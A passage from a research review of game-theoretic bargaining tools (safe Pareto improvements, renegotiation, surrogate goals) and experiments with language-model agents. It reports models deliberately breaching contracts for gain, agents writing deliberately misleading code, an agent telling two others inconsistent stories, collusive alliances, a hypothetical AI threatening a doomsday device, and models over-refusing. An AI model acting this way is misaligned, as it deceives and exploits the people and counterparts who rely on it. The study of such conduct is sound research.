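More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an improvement with payments exists if no outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions has the highest total payoff in the whole game. If some surviving outcomes do, the result requires a player who gets the same payoff in all of those. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest among the surviving outcomes, and the player must have at least one other payoff.

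They also consider players who cannot pay each other but can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. This can help because every payoff has to follow the same formula, and sometimes the only way to improve one player's result is to choose an outcome that would improve the other's by too much. Destroying the excess keeps the games matched. In two-player games where ordinary token games offer no benefit, however, this method can benefit only one player.

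Outsiders make improvements possible in almost every game. In ordinary Chicken, the towns could agree never to collide and to make payments that leave each with what the slips would have given it in the original game. If both write "dare", they swerve and get 6 in total but must end up with −18, so they pay 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this payment in advance. If each town writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The towns split the price, and each expects 3 instead of 2.67.

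The sale must not affect how the towns play. The towns must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no other dealings with them, and they must not learn the price until afterwards, because the price would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. If these conditions hold and the buyer thinks every surviving outcome is possible, the scheme fails only if all the surviving outcomes have the same total and no other outcome has a higher total.

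To see how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They compared token games with two alternatives. The simpler one is to agree on a fixed outcome that is better than every outcome that might otherwise have happened. The other is Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 method, in which people tell the representatives who play for them to pursue different payoffs in a restricted version of the game.

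| Method | Some improvement exists | Both players can gain | They prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| One fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, destroying payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
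| Changed instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |

Token games with payments do far better than everything else in the first column, but in 33% of all the games they could help only one player. The other player would have no reason to object to the agreement, but also no reason to put effort into it. If we count only games where both players can gain, the lead over changed instructions with payments is small. Random payoffs may also be a poor guide to real disputes, which often centre on a damaging clash.

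### Programs that renegotiate

Token games need a joint agreement before play. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead ask what a player would choose to put in its own program. They study renegotiation programs, which contain an ordinary program as a default and work like this:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
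3. If this outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, follow the default.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the weight for its values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, both make the same demands as before. When these clash, they carry out a shared proposal to fight for control without using the device, which is far less destructive.

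Each player has a reason to use such a program, because the result is better if both sides renegotiate and their proposals match, and unchanged otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating is never worse in expectation, provided players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to do it.

The proposals may not match, though. After a failed attempt to schedule the meeting, Ashby's program might propose slot 1 and Brant's slot 2, which would repeat the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. Ashby's program could accept slot 1, worth 3 to Ashby and 1 to Brant, along with every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either town. Brant's could do the same for slot 2. The best outcome in both sets is slot 3, which gives each town 1, so the assistants choose it. If Brant's program had also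 accepted slot 1, Ashby could still have got its 3.

Ashby takes little risk by including slot 3. Slot 3 gives Brant 1, the same as conceding slot 1 would, so the offer doesn't reward Brant for holding out. The sets must also depend on the other side's program. If Ashby always included slot 3, the programs might choose it when they would otherwise have found something better for Ashby.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, players will prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. They call this payoff the Pareto meet minimum. The floor in the folk theorems is instead the lowest payoff that hostile opponents can hold a player to. They also show that these methods cannot guarantee more than the Pareto meet minimum.

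In opening-day Chicken, the efficient outcomes give each town at least 1, so under the guarantee two towns that both dare would get 1 each instead of −9. But the guarantee also makes daring at least as good as swerving, whatever the rival does. Against a rival that dares, a town now gets 1 either way. Against a rival that swerves, it still gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. If both towns respond by always daring, each gets 1, which is less than the 2.67 it could expect in the original game's mixed equilibrium.

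To prevent this, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a condition it calls participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. A stricter condition would require the demands the agent would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join and there would be no safety net. It would meet the first condition but fail the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

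The agenda also reports a flaw in the published procedure for announcing sets. The procedure offers the guarantee to any program that uses this form of renegotiation, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the researchers have not yet confirmed it formally.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats by giving the threatener something else to threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his AI agent care exactly as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements.

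Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat is equally bad for her, and it has the same chance of making Bob's agent give in, so she loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't weaken Alice's position, and nobody has to decide how much she deserves. But it works only if she believes that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way.

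Alice also needs a reason to switch to the surrogate threat, since she is otherwise indifferent. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests having the agent respond equally to both threats even if Alice would lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate one. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that a threatener who would lose less if bargaining breaks down is in a stronger bargaining position.

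Suppose Alice's original threat would cost Bob 10 and herself 6, and the Nash bargaining solution sets Bob's payment to her, *x*. The payment maximises (10 − *x*)(*x* + 6), so Bob pays 2. If the surrogate threat costs Alice only 4, and Bob's agent treats it as costing Bob 10, the payment rises to 3. Bob pays 1 more whenever they settle and saves 10 whenever talks fail and Alice carries out her threat. He is better off on average if talks fail more than one time in eleven.

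The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends choosing a surrogate goal that is unrelated to the original goal. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate for someone who wants to stay alive, because a death threat would target both goals. Even when the goals are unrelated, a threatener may threaten both to apply as much pressure as possible.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a policy. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead, at the same cost. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled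 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in.

They tried four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. The model works in three separate steps. It decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the ordinary one, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones.
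4. The model works in the same three steps, but after fine-tuning for the translation.

The separate steps are there because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match, and the three-step method was a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The fine-tuning experiments used only GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. That model often refused to do the translation, so its three-step results cover just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

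A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. Bob, for example, doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In 1,216 situations where a model could prevent money from burning, the three-step method changed the probability that it did so by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

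These experiments show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike. A surrogate goal also requires the threatener to believe this policy and switch to the surrogate threat, which the experiments didn't test because no threatener took part. The models are several generations old, and before the researchers adjusted the prompts, some never gave in to any threat while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Each scenario offered only two responses. In reality Bob might answer hostile advertisements with some of his own, and we don't know what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

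### Why a party might still refuse

The parties may want different improvements. In Chicken with the option to concede, the towns could use the 2 spare units to raise all of Ashby's payoffs by 2 and leave Brant's alone, or do the reverse. Both are safe Pareto improvements, but each town prefers the one that raises its own payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is less dangerous than the original dispute because failing to agree only returns the towns to the original game, though they may then collide. The Pareto meet minimum is a partial answer because it guarantees something without requiring the towns to agree on a particular improvement.

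The towns must also expect players to treat the token game like the original one. That is plausible for programs that respond only to relative payoffs, but human crews might become bolder when a clash means losing 2 instead of 9. If each town dares with probability *d* in the token game, each expects 4 − 6*d*². This is about 3.83 at the original rate of 1/6, but if the rate rises above 47%, each town expects less than the 2.67 it could expect in the original game.

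Even an improvement that would benefit everyone may not be worth offering. Ashby may fear that Brant will bargain harder once it knows Ashby is willing to take part, whether or not Brant takes part itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this won't happen. They reason that it would be self-defeating, because Ashby can withhold its offer from anyone who bargains harder against participants. But agents may be unable to verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances. They may also base their demands on crude signs, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

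Oesterheld has identified a further gap in the argument. Even if a surrogate goal is better for Bob than letting his agent respond to threats as it normally would, it doesn't follow that he should adopt one, because another policy, such as refusing all threats, might be better still. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding changes that improve on any program a player might have chosen.

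The order in which Bob adopts a surrogate goal and fixes his demands may also matter. If he adopts the goal first, he will already care about the new threats when he decides how hard to bargain. If he fixes his demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect him, he has little reason to be moderate, and Alice has less reason to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries about commitments that prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal later. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and then a war might leave nobody alive to approve the change. They could add an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

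## Do AI agents cooperate more when they are given these tools?

Researchers have put language models into games where another agent's interests conflict with theirs and an agent can gain by cheating, then added some of the tools from earlier sections and measured what changed. The experiments described earlier showed that models can simulate a neighbour's consent and can respond to a harmless threat as if it were real, but no other party in those experiments had anything to gain.

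### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

An early experiment of this kind tested universalisation. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and a second month at that rate empties the lake.

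Most models destroyed the resource, and even the best one kept it going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers then added a warning to the agents' prompts that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. With this warning, the resource lasted about four months longer on average.

But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable catch, so they may have done better because they knew that number, not because they had asked what would happen if everyone did the same. Giving some agents only the number would help to separate these explanations.

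Newer models don't seem any more inclined to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In games played once, without tools to support cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in a public goods game, which is the game most like the lake. The models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned trust or the common good.

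This differed from GovSim in that each game ended after one choice, the players couldn't talk, and nobody tried the universalisation prompt. Kundu and colleagues got newer models to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but mostly by telling them that the other player was similar to them. A prompt also isn't binding, so if four owners on the lake use it and the fifth doesn't, the fifth owner's agent can take more while the others hold back.

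### Four mechanisms in the same games

Tewolde and colleagues therefore looked for tools that work among selfish agents. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and two others. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for whoever named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut. To each game they added one of four mechanisms:

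1. Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
2. Reputation: players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's past partners.
3. Mediation: players may hand their move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else has delegated.
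4. Contracts: players may agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if both players delegate to it, like the flexible lawyer of Kalai and colleagues. A good contract makes a defector pay a cooperator, as in the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues.

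In the table, 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

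Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller reputation records, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium in these games. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so theory does not predict these differences, which depend on which equilibrium the models reach. The ranking of repetition and mediation is uncertain because the gap between them is smaller than the margin of error on the repetition figure.

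Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Fuller records of past behavior made the results slightly worse, even though they distinguish a player who punished a cheat from a player who cheated. Perhaps the models handled long histories poorly. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet.

The last column comes from a calculation in which the models stay fixed but owners gradually switch to whichever ones score best. This selection drives out the cooperators when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it drives out the models that use the mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes identified delegating as its best option and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

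Contracts also moved money between the players. When all models were equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff under contracts, while GPT-4o earned 45%. The owner of an agent that negotiates poorly could therefore get much less than the group average.

### Contracts for a longer task

In many agreements, one side has to help before it gets anything back. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour, two neutral ones and none of the other player's. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each leftover chip adds 5. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two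 Qwen3 models) played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, in most cases once per board.

In the comparison condition, players could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but the promises were not binding. On average, players failed to pay 32% of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B.

In the main contract condition, the players negotiated over which tiles each would pay for. A judge model turned their agreement into a list that a program could apply. Once both players approved the list, the game collected the chips automatically. A player who couldn't pay lost all its points. These contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

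Contracts in ordinary language could be worse than no contract. On 20 boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with an ordinary-language contract that a judge model interpreted at each step. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four tiles on average, so the players still had to make further deals. With ordinary-language contracts, they accepted only half as many. In 94% of refusals, they said the contract made the deal unnecessary, even though it didn't cover enough tiles.

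On another 40 boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. Coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Red could have asked for more. Red gets 70 by walking straight to the goal, and Blue gets nothing without help. If Red pays for one of Blue's steps and Blue pays for two of Red's, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65. Red has to plan a new route over blue tiles as well as negotiate to find this deal, and Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models often missed such opportunities.

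Stronger players did press their advantage in a third type of contract, which transferred points when a player reached the goal. This simpler currency made lopsided deals easier to reach. On the boards where only Blue needed help, 39% of games had contracts that would transfer points in only one direction. Red gained a net 7.4 points on average when it made take-it-or-leave-it demands.

### Keeping a contract when breaking it would pay

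In both sets of contract experiments, the agents chose whether to sign, but the software then carried out the agreement, so agents that signed had to pay if they could. Software also carried out the commitments in the experiments where reinforcement-learning agents learned which ones to make.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed the enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. A customer and a caterer agree on food deliveries over eleven weeks. The customer can pay in six of them, and the caterer delivers in the five weeks between. To separate compliance from bargaining skill, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts. In the main comparison, the other party was a program that kept the contract until it detected a breach and then stopped dealing, much like GRIM.

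The models were again told to maximise their own utility. Depending on the model and its role, they broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It averaged 366 units of utility, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. The caterer can't retaliate after the last delivery, so the reasoning is the same as for season twenty on the lake. Requiring payment in advance would only give the caterer a similar incentive to break the contract.

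Caterers broke contracts too. Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the contract in 42% of its games as caterer. In one of those games, it delivered the food until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then stopped.

Breaches remained common even as the chance that a contract could be fulfilled rose from 55% to 95%, so difficulty doesn't explain most of them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified about 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers'.

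Adding an instruction not to break the contract first, or a statement that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers earned roughly what the honest program did, and caterers earned substantially less. The statement about future dealings was only text in the prompt, so we can't infer from this how the models would behave over a real series of contracts.

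Binmore would say that the models followed their instructions. A constrained maximiser, in Gauthier's sense, would have paid the last bill, because its counterpart was keeping the agreement. So these models aren't constrained maximisers by default when their owners tell them to maximise. An owner who wants a trustworthy agent has to tell it to be trustworthy, and the other side would want evidence of that instruction.

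The models were better at protecting themselves. They stopped performing in about 90% to 100% of the games in which the other party never performed its side. Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop as a caterer and lost about 20 units on average before it did.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents may behave differently when they really will meet again. In *SCARCE*, five coding agents each have to rebuild a series of programs, usually with 25 minutes per task. They share one machine for running code and bid for time on it from a limited budget. Their instructions make bids the main basis for deciding who goes first, but don't tell them to form alliances or return favours.

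Recent large models reciprocated and showed concern for their reputations. Judge models found reciprocity in 19% of Claude Opus 5's negotiating rounds and concern for reputation in 30%. Some agents gave up a better slot to honour an earlier deal, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Older and smaller models mostly used ordinary scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

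The researchers tested the effect of memory using GLM-5.3. Agents that could remember earlier dealings formed coalitions in 27% of rounds and exchanged favours in 18%. Agents without memory did neither. This fits the theory of repeated games, since an agent can't reward or punish behaviour it doesn't remember.

Claude Opus 5 took part in both the catering and the coding experiments, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast between them. But the two sets of percentages measure different things. Opus 5 passed up a better option to stay loyal to an ally in 11% of its coding rounds. To compare this with its record as a caterer, we would also need to know how often it chose a better option over staying loyal.

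These alliances sometimes shut others out. In three of the eight models, agents favoured an ally over a rival with a similar claim in 2% to 6% of rounds. Very occasionally, an agent told two others inconsistent stories to stop them from coordinating. Many alliances also collapsed into bidding wars late in the run. *SCARCE* doesn't establish whether the agents' rules helped the group complete more work, and it doesn't compare the results with those of a central scheduler. An auctioneer could also reasonably call it collusion when two agents take turns winning, even though the agents may think the arrangement is fair.

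### Programs that models write and read

If models can understand a counterpart's code, access to it could let them rely less on past behaviour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These scores are good, but a negotiator that misjudges one program in eight can still lose a lot when that program defects.

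Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the fishing game. Each program received the other's code as an input. After each ten-round match, both agents saw the results and each other's programs and rewrote their own, until each had written ten versions. The agents also played the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 point for collecting any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour.

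The experiment compared three kinds of agent: payoff-maximising agents, told only to get the highest payoff; cooperative agents, also told not to deceive or exploit; and deceptive agents, encouraged to deceive. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive code and lost only moderately to the others. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often, and only they wrote misleading code with any frequency, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a calculation of long-run selection, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising agents took over.

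It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from transparent code. The programs analysed each other most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which needs only the other player's last move. Repeating the experiment with hidden code would show how much transparency added, but the main experiments compare only prompts.

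Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one agent's program in response to the other's. In the Climbing Game, the agents each get 11 if both choose the first option, but each lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. In this game and two similar ones, the agents settled on the best outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet to collect food, their performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

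In all these games, both agents wanted the same result, so neither had a reason to write a program that cheats. They also took turns, each writing its program after reading a fixed version of the other's. The results show that code can help agents coordinate, but the games don't test the commitments that make program equilibrium useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### More agreements or better ones?

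Models reach agreements easily. When Sajja and colleagues had the three models bargain with one another in six environments, 159 out of 162 negotiations ended in a contract. But 15% of the contracts could be expected to leave at least one party worse off than with no deal, even if both complied. When prices and deliveries were very unpredictable, contracts benefited both parties on average in only three of the nine model pairings in one environment and seven in another.

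Unless a prompt suggested it, the models rarely added clauses for shortfalls, such as delivering the missing food later or reducing the next payment. Such clauses can make a contract more valuable without making it less likely to be fulfilled. But when the researchers prompted the models to include them, the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil, so the models may also have chosen the wrong clauses.

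Training can raise the rate of agreement further. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether a therapist should report a client's confession when an innocent person is in prison. Two copies of the model negotiated from opposing positions, such as strict rule-following and flexible improvisation. Another model judged whether they had agreed and scored their final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it expanded people's knowledge, wellbeing and ability to act. If the copies failed to agree within seven turns, the score was 0.

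During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original's in 57% or 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated their answers. The 57% figure varied by about 10 points between runs. The trained model won 68% or 73% of comparisons with a model trained towards the same goal without negotiation.

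The researchers didn't measure how well the agreements served each side. They acknowledge that faster agreement might mean premature compromise. The scoring encourages this, because even a poor agreement can score above 0 and neither side has a fallback that would make walking away worthwhile. An agent trained this way might concede too readily to someone who has a fallback. They also didn't test which part of the training helped, so practice on difficult dilemmas may have mattered more than the negotiation.

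### From these games to real institutions

Most of these experiments leave out the hardest parts of negotiating a norm. Except in the dilemmas used in training, the game sets the agents' goals. Even in the catering game, where each side has private information, the customer knows exactly what each dish is worth to it, and the caterer knows the probability of each ingredient price and each loss. Brant, by contrast, would first have to work out how much it values quiet evenings during its festival, and then convince Ashby.

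Enforcement is also free and nearly perfect where it exists. The towns would have to pay for inspectors and argue over unclear cases, and they might not trust whoever decides them. None of the contracts lets the parties amend it later, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone builds a hatchery and a rule loses its original purpose. *SCARCE* comes closer, because its agents invent rules and carry them into new tasks, but an operator still owns the machine and runs the auction.

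The failures may carry over to real institutions better than the successes. Near-perfect cooperation under automatic enforcement is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could get away with cheating. An agent that breaks a clear contract with a reliable partner for a small gain would probably also break a vaguer norm when the temptation is greater. Real institutions have one advantage over the catering game, because the parties usually expect to deal with each other again. The models broke far fewer contracts when a prompt merely told them that they would.
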